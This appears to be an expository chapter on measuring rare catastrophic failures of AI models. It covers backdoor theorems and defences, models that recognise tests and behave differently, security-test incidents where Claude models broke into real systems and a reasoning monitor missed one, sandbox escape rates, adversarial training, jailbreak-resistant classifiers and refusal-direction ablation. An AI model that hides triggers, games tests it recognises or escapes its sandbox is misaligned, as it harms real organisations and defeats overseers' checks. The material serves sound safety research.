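*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that testing cannot rule out that a model will behave differently later. If secure digital signatures exist, a supplier can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient tester who sees only the model's outputs can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The supplier can still trigger the backdoor by slightly changing any input.

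The theorem is reassuring for ordinary users. If no feasible search finds an input on which the two models differ, then drawing customers' requests at random will not find one either. The altered model's catastrophe rate on those requests is practically the same as the original's, so a high-probability guarantee for them would remain true. But the guarantee no longer applies once a customer has the supplier's secret. One successful attack in a year of a billion requests is a rate of 10⁻⁹, a hundred times the target.

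A second theorem shows that, for certain learning methods based on random features, a supplier can plant a backdoor that an inspector cannot detect even with the full weights and the training data. The supplier can do this even when required to use a prescribed algorithm and dataset, by controlling only the random numbers used in training. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and covers only those methods, so it does not show that every language model can be backdoored this way.

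These results are about clearing a model before it is used. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center, 2024) studies an easier task, in which a defender receives one input while the model is in use and must decide whether it is a trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues had already shown that a defender can clean a model in this setting if the model's behaviour is smooth enough, and Christiano and colleagues wanted to avoid that assumption.

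They define the task as a game:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an input distribution and an ordinary function from some class. The function gives yes-or-no answers, such as approving or rejecting a design.
2. Chance picks one input from the distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker replaces the function with another from the same class. The new function must give a different answer on the trigger, but may differ from the original on at most a share ε of inputs.
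4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender would have no chance if the attacker could choose the original function after seeing the trigger. Suppose each function in the class answers yes on exactly one input and no on all others. The attacker could start with the function that answers yes on the trigger and replace it with one that answers yes somewhere else. Whether or not the attacker had replaced the function, the defender would see an input with the answer no and a function that answers yes at some unrelated point. This class has a VC dimension of only 1, so even a very restrictive assumption about the class would not help.

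When the trigger is chosen at random and the defender has unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus a constant multiple of d × ε, where d is the VC dimension, or one half if that is larger. Reliable defence is therefore possible only if ε is much smaller than 1/d.

The defence uses random examples of the model's behaviour to predict its answer on a given input. If ε is small, the examples almost certainly include none of the altered answers, so the prediction reflects the original function. The defender repeats this with fresh examples, takes the majority prediction and rejects the input if the model's answer differs from it. Rare triggers are therefore easier to defend against, even though testing is less likely to find them.

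The defence is impractical for a large network. A network with a billion weights has a VC dimension of about two trillion, as given earlier, so ε has to be far below 5 × 10⁻¹³. To guarantee at most 1% false alarms, the defence needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ examples for each prediction, or 400,000 years of the assistant's traffic. It would then work only against triggers rarer than about 10⁻¹⁵. A test of 300 billion requests can find triggers more common than about 10⁻¹¹, so neither method covers triggers with frequencies between about 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹¹. A false-alarm rate of 1% would also mean rejecting ten million harmless requests a year.

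A realistic defender also has limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues prove that any class of functions that can be learned efficiently can also be defended efficiently, but the reverse is not true. Decision trees of moderate size are a natural example of a class that is easier to defend than to learn. When all inputs are equally likely, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. However, under strong cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits of moderate size. One of these assumptions is that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was the original.

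Large neural networks can imitate such circuits, so if the assumptions hold, no efficient defence can work for every possible network. One may still exist for the networks that training produces. It would have to rely on something those networks have in common, which is a structural assumption about the class or the training process.

The random trigger is also an assumption. It fits an attacker who needs a method that works for whatever input comes up, but not a model that misbehaves whenever it classifies its input as real use. For that model, deployment itself is the trigger, so many examples from deployment will show the altered behaviour.

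### Models that suspect a test

Current models often recognise that they may be in a test. In December 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests new models before their release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening. In one of the institute's alignment evaluations, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

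The 96% is how often the model considered, during testing, that it might be in a test. It is not a catastrophe rate, and it does not show that the model behaved any differently. Nor does it show that the model can tell tests from real use, since the model might have the same thought in 96% of real conversations.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a model's tendency to distinguish tests from deployment separately from its ability to do so. To test the ability, UK AISI took tasks from its own staff's use of a coding agent and ran them through its test set-up. Because the tasks match, a model that can still tell the test records from the real ones must be using some other feature of the set-up.

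How much a failure-free test shows depends on whether the model suspected a test even in the 4% of cases where it showed no sign of suspicion. Suppose it was unsuspecting in those cases, never suspects a test in real use, and acts catastrophically only when unsuspecting. Then 4% of the test shows its real behaviour, and the operators need 25 times as many requests, or 7.5 trillion instead of 300 billion. If the model misbehaved every time it was unsuspecting, 75 test cases would expose it with 95% probability. But if it was suspicious in those 4% of cases too and left no trace of it, ε could be zero, and no number of such tests would help.

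A small experiment suggests that suspicion of being tested can change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison uses a single artificial task.

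If catastrophes followed the same pattern, an obvious test would understate their rate by a factor of about five, and the operators could compensate by running five times as many requests. But peralice measured this ratio for a common and fairly minor kind of misbehaviour. Nobody has measured it for failures as rare as 1 in 100 billion, where it could be much larger.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that Anthropic's automated audit gave Mythos 5.2 a high score for awareness of being tested in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A high score means that readings of the model's internals linked this awareness to a concrete choice. But cheema found little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, and the operators would need both to correct a measured rate.

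### Security tests that reached real systems

A model may also take more risks during testing if it thinks nothing is real, so its behaviour after testing could be either safer or riskier. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident and examined the first three in more depth.

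In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The incidents involved four models and seven runs. In the one that most concerned Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside computers installed it. The model then used a password or key leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. None of this met the definition of catastrophe used for the assistant.

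Anthropic had seen no warning of misbehaviour this severe in its tests before release. None of those tests was a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The situation therefore resembles a hidden trigger that nobody planted and that had zero probability of appearing in the earlier tests. When Anthropic later simulated the situation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs.

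The incidents give very different failure rates depending on which runs count as the distribution:

| Distribution | Harmful runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of security tests in which a model might have reached the internet | 6 of about 141,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Anthropic's wider search, including many unrelated tests and training runs | 7 of about 481 million | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Simulated version of the Mythos 5 situation | about 80% | 0.8 |

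All three figures describe the same kind of behaviour, but none of them can be used to predict its rate in ordinary use. The models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, and Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely when nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack. The counts also depend on a search method that can miss incidents, as the first search did when it overlooked the set of transcripts containing the fourth incident.

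The 80% is still useful to the assistant's operators as a warning about unfamiliar situations. If a situation leads to catastrophe 80% of the time, the assistant can meet its target only if that situation occurs in fewer than about 1 in 80 billion requests, and nobody can check this for a situation they haven't thought of.

Anthropic also had trouble establishing what the models believed. In July it attributed the attacks to a mistaken belief that the targets were simulated, because the models had written this in their reasoning. In September it withdrew that explanation as too strong. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised the evidence as real in only 1% of its steps.

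The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When they strengthened the evidence that the target was real, just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. It went on acting outside the test environment in about 45% of runs with or without the stronger evidence. Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

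The model's recent history also mattered. A reminder to stay within the permitted systems stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step, but only 40% when it came three steps earlier. This trigger is much more complex than the on-off condition in Srivastava's proofs, and a realistic test has to reproduce a long history. The original runs took 10 to 34 hours of active work. At ten hours each, 300 billion tests would take about 340 million machine-years.

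Anthropic tested whether several monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But a monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. The model and the monitor failed for the same reason, and failures with a common cause remove most of the benefit of a checker.

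In a separate incident, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access deliberately for a security test, not through a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent). This is strong evidence of a high failure rate in that test, but 43 runs provide no information about rates near 10⁻¹¹ in other settings.

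*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that evaluators count bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. In the paper's simulated versions of the UK AISI test, Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for models from other companies.

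Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when the model may have recognised the test. In Anthropic's simulated version of its own incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realise they are being evaluated. An improvement from training should carry over to real systems, but one that depends on recognising tests may disappear there. The 30% could also overstate the rate in real systems, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

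## Searching for failures and training them away

Testers can search for dangerous requests instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. In adversarial training, an adversary, which may be a person, a program or another model, proposes requests that might make the assistant act catastrophically. The catastrophe detector flags catastrophic answers, the developers train the assistant to handle those requests safely, and the adversary attacks the new version. The loop ends when the adversary stops finding failures.

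### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016, Christiano gave the loop a formal setting, which he called learning with catastrophes. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each producing a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, the learner can run the catastrophe detector on any transcript, including invented ones, so training can start before the agent has any real users. The detector is unavailable in real use because nobody has time to review each action, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure. The learner is judged by the probability of such a failure and by its total reward if none occurs. It should receive about as much reward as the best available policy (a rule for choosing actions) that never makes a catastrophic decision.

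Christiano assumes that at least one policy avoids catastrophe whatever the world does. The detector should flag a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in a plausible situation, so that the agent doesn't have to handle absurd situations.

Because the learner can ask about invented transcripts, the task is not obviously impossible. In the valve example, the learner could infer nothing about the fourth kind of request from safe actions for the other three. Here it can invent a request of the fourth kind, try opening the valve and ask whether the result is catastrophic. It also doesn't have to wait 100 billion requests, on average, for a situation with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to occur.

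Suppose the learner can ask unlimited questions. Before each episode, it can search every possible situation for one in which the agent would act catastrophically, train the agent on it, and repeat until none is left. If each situation allows two actions and at least one of K candidate policies is always safe, the learner can take whichever action most of the remaining candidates favour. When the search finds a situation in which that action is catastrophic, the learner discards every candidate that favoured it, which is at least half of them. It therefore needs at most log₂ K corrections. For a network with a billion 16-bit weights, a worst-case guarantee takes at most 16 billion corrections, whereas the bound for random examples required 1.1 × 10²¹ examples and guaranteed only a catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹¹.

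The obstacle is searching through 10⁴⁰⁰ possible requests. Christiano considered replacing this search with an adversary that learns. Before each real episode, the agent and the adversary play a series of games in which the adversary controls the agent's surroundings and wins if the transcript is catastrophic. Each win is used to train both, penalizing the agent and rewarding the adversary, and the series starts again. Once the adversary loses N games in a row, the agent moves on to the real episode. Christiano saw serious problems with this approach and did not think it could work on its own.

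### What the adversary has to find

Adversarial training supports a guarantee only if the adversary can find, in a reasonable time, every kind of failure that will occur in use. Suppose the assistant starts with a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁶, spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of failure. The adversary finds 990 of them, training removes those completely, and further attacks find nothing. The other ten kinds still add up to a rate of 10⁻⁸, a thousand times the target of 10⁻¹¹. To reach the target, adversarial training has to remove all but 1 part in 100,000 of the original risk, and the remaining failures will be the ones this adversary is worst at finding.

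Training also has to fix every failure of the same kind as the example the adversary found, without creating new kinds of failure.

### Learning from weaker agents

One way to build a better adversary is to study how earlier versions of the model failed. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* with two kinds of simulated agent. A catastrophe meant hitting a wall for the agent that drove a car, and falling over for the one that kept a humanoid body standing. The adversary could choose the shape of the track or the starting posture, but only from the distribution on which the agent had trained.

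A well-trained agent fails too rarely for an adversary to learn much from its failures. A typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen far more often, so Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on records from those versions to predict which postures would lead to a fall. The adversary then drew a batch of postures at random, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. The table gives the median over five agents of each type.

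| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes to find a failure by random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Episodes to find a failure with the adversary | 5 | 33 |
| Saving in episodes (range over the five agents) | 198 times (65 to 250) | 3,100 times (2,100 to 3,800) |
| Time by random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with the adversary | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Extra time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

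Random testing would have needed more episodes than the humanoid's entire training to have a 95% chance of finding a single fall. A developer who ran fewer test episodes would probably have seen no falls and thought the agent was safe.

If the assistant's catastrophe rate were 10⁻¹¹ and the saving were again 3,100 times, the adversary would find a failure after about 32 million requests on average, which is 12 days of the assistant's traffic instead of 100 years. But the saving depends on weaker agents failing in related ways, and Uesato and colleagues accept that the method is insufficient when this assumption is false. The assumption is reasonable for a humanoid, because a posture that is hard to recover from is hard for every version of the agent, but it is less reasonable for failures that take skill. If a language model has only just become able to tell tests from real use, the records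 of its weaker predecessors will contain none of the failures that this ability makes possible.

Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler adversary that replayed the situations where the agent had failed during training. This usually worked better than random testing on the humanoid. But one humanoid agent had learned to handle every replayed situation and still fell in others.

### A filter for injuries

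Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, applied the full cycle of searching for failures and training them away to a language task. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) used one model to continue short excerpts from fan fiction by a sentence, and a second model, the classifier, to block any sentence in which a character was injured. They counted any such sentence that got past the classifier as a catastrophe.

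The researchers trained the first classifier on about 166,000 labelled snippets and then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors wrote injurious snippets that the classifier would accept, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 paraphrased them. In the last round, the contractors had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on all the data they had collected so far. The attacks contributed about 18,900 snippets in total.

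The classifier also used a very strict threshold, blocking any sentence to which it assigned more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious. As a result, it rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. This did little harm to the stories, because the first model could write another sentence, and raters thought the filtered stories were about as good as the unfiltered ones.

Ziegler and colleagues then ran the classifiers on 100,033 ordinary snippets, 2,447 of them injurious. The classifier missed two injuries before adversarial training and two after. Two misses are about 0.08% of the injuries (95% interval 0.01% to 0.3%) and 2 in 100,000 of all the snippets. The second rate is two million times the assistant's target. The test was also too small to show whether training had helped. Even zero misses after training would have been weak evidence of improvement, because a classifier with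 the original miss rate would also miss nothing about one time in seven.

Attackers did need more time. Without the tool, contractors took 20 minutes on average to get an injury past the first classifier and 44 minutes to get one past the last. With the tool, the average rose from 13 to 26 minutes. Doubling the time an attack takes is useful against people with limited patience, but 26 minutes is still not long.

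The paper reported greater robustness to attack, with some failures remaining. Redwood later judged the project more harshly and regretted the positive tone of its first announcement. Redwood had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury, and it fell well short. One researcher took about 40 minutes with the tool to write a sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

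Redwood suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise its attackers' style. Many contractors had reused the same tricks, and the researchers had updated the model only once while collecting the final attacks. Most of the contractors' examples were also borderline, so the classifier had seen few blatant ones. Redwood thought a larger model and more frequent retraining might have done better, so it did not conclude that the method cannot work. It also thought its task was awkward, because a small model can let an injury through just by misunderstanding the sentence, whereas Redwood cared most about catastrophes that a model needs skill to cause.

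### Classifiers against misuse

AI companies now put similar filters around their products. Anthropic introduced the best-documented ones in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). They block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and are named after the constitution, the written rules that define what to block. The main concern is a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many forbidden questions.

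For the prototype, Anthropic recruited attackers through HackerOne, which runs rewards programmes for finding security flaws. It explained the system's design to them and asked them to get it to answer ten questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic called the prototype robust, but the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. An updated version raised refusals by only 0.38%, but the evidence for its robustness came from synthetic tests rather than a comparable human attack. Anthropic later said that participants in a rewards programme had found one universal jailbreak for this first generation of classifiers. The classifiers also added 23.7% to computing costs.

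*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation of the system, which closes a gap in the earlier one by judging each answer together with the conversation that led to it. A probe that uses little compute screens every exchange by reading the main model's internal activity, and a larger classifier examines the roughly 5.5% that the probe flags. In more than 1,700 hours of attack, nobody found a method that got all eight target questions answered in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An article from United Nations University puts the number of attempts at about 198,000. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic, which would be 500,000 refusals a year at the assistant's volume, compared with 440 million for the prototype.

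This is a large improvement on both counts, but the assistant's operators cannot infer from it how often such a filter would miss a catastrophe. An attack that drew full answers to seven of the eight questions would not have counted as a success, but even one catastrophic answer from the assistant is too many. Even if the 198,000 attempts had been independent draws and none had produced a harmful answer, the rule of three could not have put the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers any lower than 1.5 × 10⁻⁵.

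Developers are still trying to reduce false alarms. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that the filters on Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests in early tests than those on Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic considers the two sets equally robust. When the filters block a request, another Claude model answers it, so a false alarm inconveniences the user less than a refusal would.

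### Rates on tempting scenarios

Newer models also misbehave much less often in some tests. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Anthropic gives its models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. Pogorelec reports that Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

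O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, distinguish reaching outside the sandbox from misaligned behaviour once there. Recent Claude models still reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. A Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, says models used outside resources without reasonable authorisation at rates of 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. These figures come from a narrower count than the 39% and 3.1%, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

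Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better, but it thinks training on respecting boundaries may have helped. Mythos 5.2 scored high for test awareness more often than Mythos 5.1 did, according to cheema, so some of the improvement could also come from models recognising the test.

None of these percentages is a rate for ordinary use. The designers chose scenarios that would tempt a model, and they could lower the percentage by adding a thousand dull ones without changing the model at all. The rate in use depends on how often real work offers such a temptation:

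rate in use = (share of requests with the temptation) × (misuse rate when tempted) + (failures without it).

If every misuse were a catastrophe and 1 request in 10,000 contained the temptation, a misuse rate of 3.1% would mean a catastrophe rate of at least 3.1 × 10⁻⁶. The thirteenfold improvement carries over to real use only if real temptations resemble those in the test. The models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, so they may misbehave less often in real use than in the test.

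### When the search finds nothing

Anthropic combined three safeguards: clear instructions about the sandbox, a way for the model to report its weaknesses, and an automatic check on commands before they ran. With all three, the measured misuse rate fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5, according to 杨. The whole test has more than 1,700 scenarios. If they were independent draws, no misuse in 1,700 of them would put the rate below 0.18% with 95% confidence, but only for scenarios from the same mix.

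A targeted search that finds no catastrophes puts no limit on the catastrophe rate in use unless the operators know how the adversary's requests compare with real ones. If every catastrophic request were at least 100,000 times as likely to come from the adversary as from a customer, the operators could show with 95% confidence that the assistant meets its target using 3 million independent attempts without a catastrophe, which is about a day's worth of requests, instead of 300 years of traffic.

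But as with any mismatch between test and use, the limit no longer holds if the adversary never tries some kind of catastrophic request. Importance sampling, which reweights the results of a biased search to estimate the true rate, also fails if the search leaves out some kind of failure.

This is why companies can report unsuccessful searches only in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The company also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because the incidents in its security tests had made it less certain. Finding a failure can show that the risk was higher than people believed, but an unsuccessful search cannot show how low the risk is.

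### Relaxing the adversary's task

If an assistant proposes an unsafe design only when a request contains a particular 30-digit code, an adversary that has to write out complete requests has almost no chance of finding the failure, because it would have to guess the code.

In relaxed adversarial training, an idea that grew out of Christiano's work on worst-case guarantees, the adversary does not have to write a complete request. It can instead supply an internal state of the network, such as the pattern of activity that reading the right code would produce. The developers put the network into that state, let it finish its calculation and train it to answer safely. The adversary can also describe a set of inputs, such as "requests that contain the code". An overseer then estimates how likely the model is to act catastrophically on requests that fit the description, and the developers train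 the model to lower that estimate.

The version with internal states could in principle give a worst-case guarantee. If the states the adversary may present include every state a real request can produce, and the network answers safely from all of them, then it is safe on all requests, and nobody has to find the code.

But the internal states the adversary may present have to be limited. If it can present any state, it can choose one in which the network is about to write the catastrophic answer, and only a network that cannot write such an answer could pass. If the permitted set is too small, it will leave out states that real requests produce. To choose the right set, developers have to understand which internal states can arise and what they mean. The method therefore replaces part of the assumption about the adversary's skill with an assumption about the model's internals.

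Descriptions have a similar problem. If a description fits a share a of all requests, and the model acts catastrophically on a share c of those, then those requests contribute a × c to the catastrophe rate. For a description that fits one request in a million, c must be below 10⁻⁵ even if no other kind of request leads to catastrophe. If nobody can write a request that fits the description, the overseer cannot measure c by sampling and has to work it out from the model's weights.

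The relaxed adversary can also miss unsafe states, because a large network has far too many internal states to try one by one. If the search finds no unsafe state, the developers again have no bound on the catastrophe rate, unless they can prove that none exists.

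## Estimating failure rates too small to observe

Operators can estimate a catastrophe rate from a search for failures if they know how much more likely the search was to produce each request than a customer would be. They can also give each tested request a risk score and extrapolate the pattern of the highest scores to untested requests. Either method can produce an estimate such as 10⁻⁸ from a few thousand runs, whereas the rule of three requires 300 million tests without a failure to rule out a rate above 10⁻⁸.

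### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability that a customer's request is x. The tester draws k requests from a different distribution, the proposal, which produces x with probability q(x). Let h(x) be 1 if the assistant's answer to x is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The estimate of the catastrophe rate is

(1/k) × the sum over all k draws of h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

Each request x has weight p(x)/q(x), its probability among customer requests divided by its probability under the proposal. If a request is a thousand times more common under the proposal than among customers, each catastrophe it causes counts as a thousandth of a catastrophe. The estimate is correct on average, provided the proposal can produce every catastrophic request that a customer could send.

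Suppose one request in a million concerns a toxic gas, and the assistant answers 1% of these catastrophically and everything else safely. The true rate is then 10⁻⁸. The tester uses a proposal in which half the requests are about the gas and half are ordinary, so a gas request has a weight of 10⁻⁶/0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. Out of 10,000 draws, about 5,000 concern the gas and 50 of those lead to catastrophe. The estimate is

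50 × (2 × 10⁻⁶) / 10,000 = 10⁻⁸.

With 50 catastrophes, the typical error from chance is about 14%. Plain sampling would need 5 billion requests to find as many, so the proposal reduces the number of requests needed by a factor of 500,000.

The ideal proposal would draw only catastrophic requests, in the same proportions as customers send them. Every weight would then equal the true rate, so one draw would be enough. But building that proposal requires already knowing the rate.

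### A failure the proposal never reaches

Suppose the assistant also gives catastrophic answers to a certain kind of request about dams, which makes up 9 in 100 million of customers' requests. The true rate rises to 10⁻⁷. If the proposal never produces these requests, the estimate stays at 10⁻⁸, ten times too low. Drawing more requests from the proposal makes the tester more confident in this estimate without correcting the error.

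The routine check that the weights average 1 would not reveal the problem. Leaving out the dam requests lowers the average by 9 × 10⁻⁸, while chance moves it by about 0.01 over 10,000 draws.

If the proposal occasionally produces dam requests, the estimate is correct on average, but this hardly helps in practice. When the ordinary half of the draws includes dam requests at their natural frequency, only about one run in 2,200 will contain one. In that run, a single catastrophe with a weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 2,000 times too high. In almost every other run, the tester reports 10⁻⁸ with an apparent error of 14%. For catastrophes that don't involve the gas, the 5,000 ordinary draws rule out only rates above about 6 × 10⁻⁴.

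Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that this can happen even when the proposal could produce any input. Their example system fails when a normally distributed input is too far above or below its mean. If the limits are 5.61 standard deviations above and 5.05 below, the true failure rate is 2.3 × 10⁻⁷. A proposal centred on the upper limit will almost always give an estimate of about 10⁻⁸, because its chance of reaching the lower limit on any draw is below 10⁻²⁵. In a two-dimensional experiment, a simple version of a standard automatic method for choosing the proposal gave estimates about 50% too low, while its reported relative error was mostly under 5%.

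Failures that importance sampling misses can only make the true rate higher than the estimate. An estimate of 10⁻⁸ is therefore good evidence that the assistant's failure rate exceeds its target of 10⁻¹¹, but an estimate of 10⁻¹² is good evidence that the rate meets the target only if the proposal covers every important kind of failure.

### Rare tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on events rare enough to be hard to estimate but common enough to count. They used transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with one, two and four layers. The event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. Inputs came from eight distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, with each token drawn independently.

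To get reference probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each method only 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls to estimate them. Plain sampling would usually miss the target token with that budget. A token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times even in 4.3 billion samples, so its reference probability has a standard error of about half its value.

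Two of the four methods used importance sampling. One sampled tokens more often if they tended to raise the target's score, treating each input position separately. The other took a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs on which the target scored highly, so it could find tokens that mattered only in combination.

The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which estimates the event's probability from the network's activations on ordinary inputs, without searching for inputs that cause the event. The better one recorded the network's last internal state on 65,536 ordinary inputs and split each state into two parts. It then combined every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial states, and counted how many would produce the target. This works if the two parts vary independently. The simpler method fitted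 a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

Wu and Hilton scored the estimates by Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability r and an estimate s, it is

r/s − ln(r/s) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores 0, an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, and one ten times too high scores 1.4. The larger penalty for underestimates suits safety work, where they are more dangerous than overestimates.

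Both importance-sampling methods beat both forms of activation extrapolation. Fitting a bell curve did barely better than guessing the same constant every time. Treating positions separately worked better than the random walk on the smaller models but worse on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

The scores make all the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice. Many raw estimates were zero, which would make the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first corrected each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. The assistant's operators have no known catastrophe rates to fit such a curve to. A single unwanted token is also much easier to define, and to block, than a dangerous engineering plan.

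Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling works only if someone can find the failures. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but it is easy to estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random. Failures would be similarly hard to find in an assistant that fails only on a secret 30-digit code. Training a model to lower the extrapolated estimate could also be a new way to make failures rarer, whereas training it to lower an importance sampling estimate amounts to ordinary adversarial training. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, the Alignment Research Center's summary of the work, acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods might have beaten the two Wu and Hilton tried.

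One such family is multilevel splitting, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* adapts to Wu and Hilton's problem. The method breaks a rare event into more common steps. If a failure requires passing eight stages, and one in ten of the runs that reach each stage passes it, the probability of failure is 10⁻⁸. The tester keeps the runs that pass a stage, makes varied copies of them, and continues these to the next stage. With 1,000 runs per stage, this takes 8,000 runs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to half-written answers, allocating more samples to those that seem more likely to end in failure. It samples only from the original model, so it needs no separate proposal.

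Splitting needs a score that shows how close a run is to failure. The ideal score would be the probability that the run eventually fails, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that calculating this probability before the model writes its first token is the original problem of estimating the failure rate. If a failure comes without warning, splitting cannot favour the runs that lead to it.

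### A less safe copy of the model

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can receive a safe answer a thousand times and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 313 harmful requests and five safety-trained models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

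One way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to each request with fewer samples is to draw answers from a less safe copy of the same model, called the proposal. The difference between the model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests gives a "refusal direction". Partly removing this component from the model's activity while it writes makes it refuse less often. Each harmful answer is then weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal.

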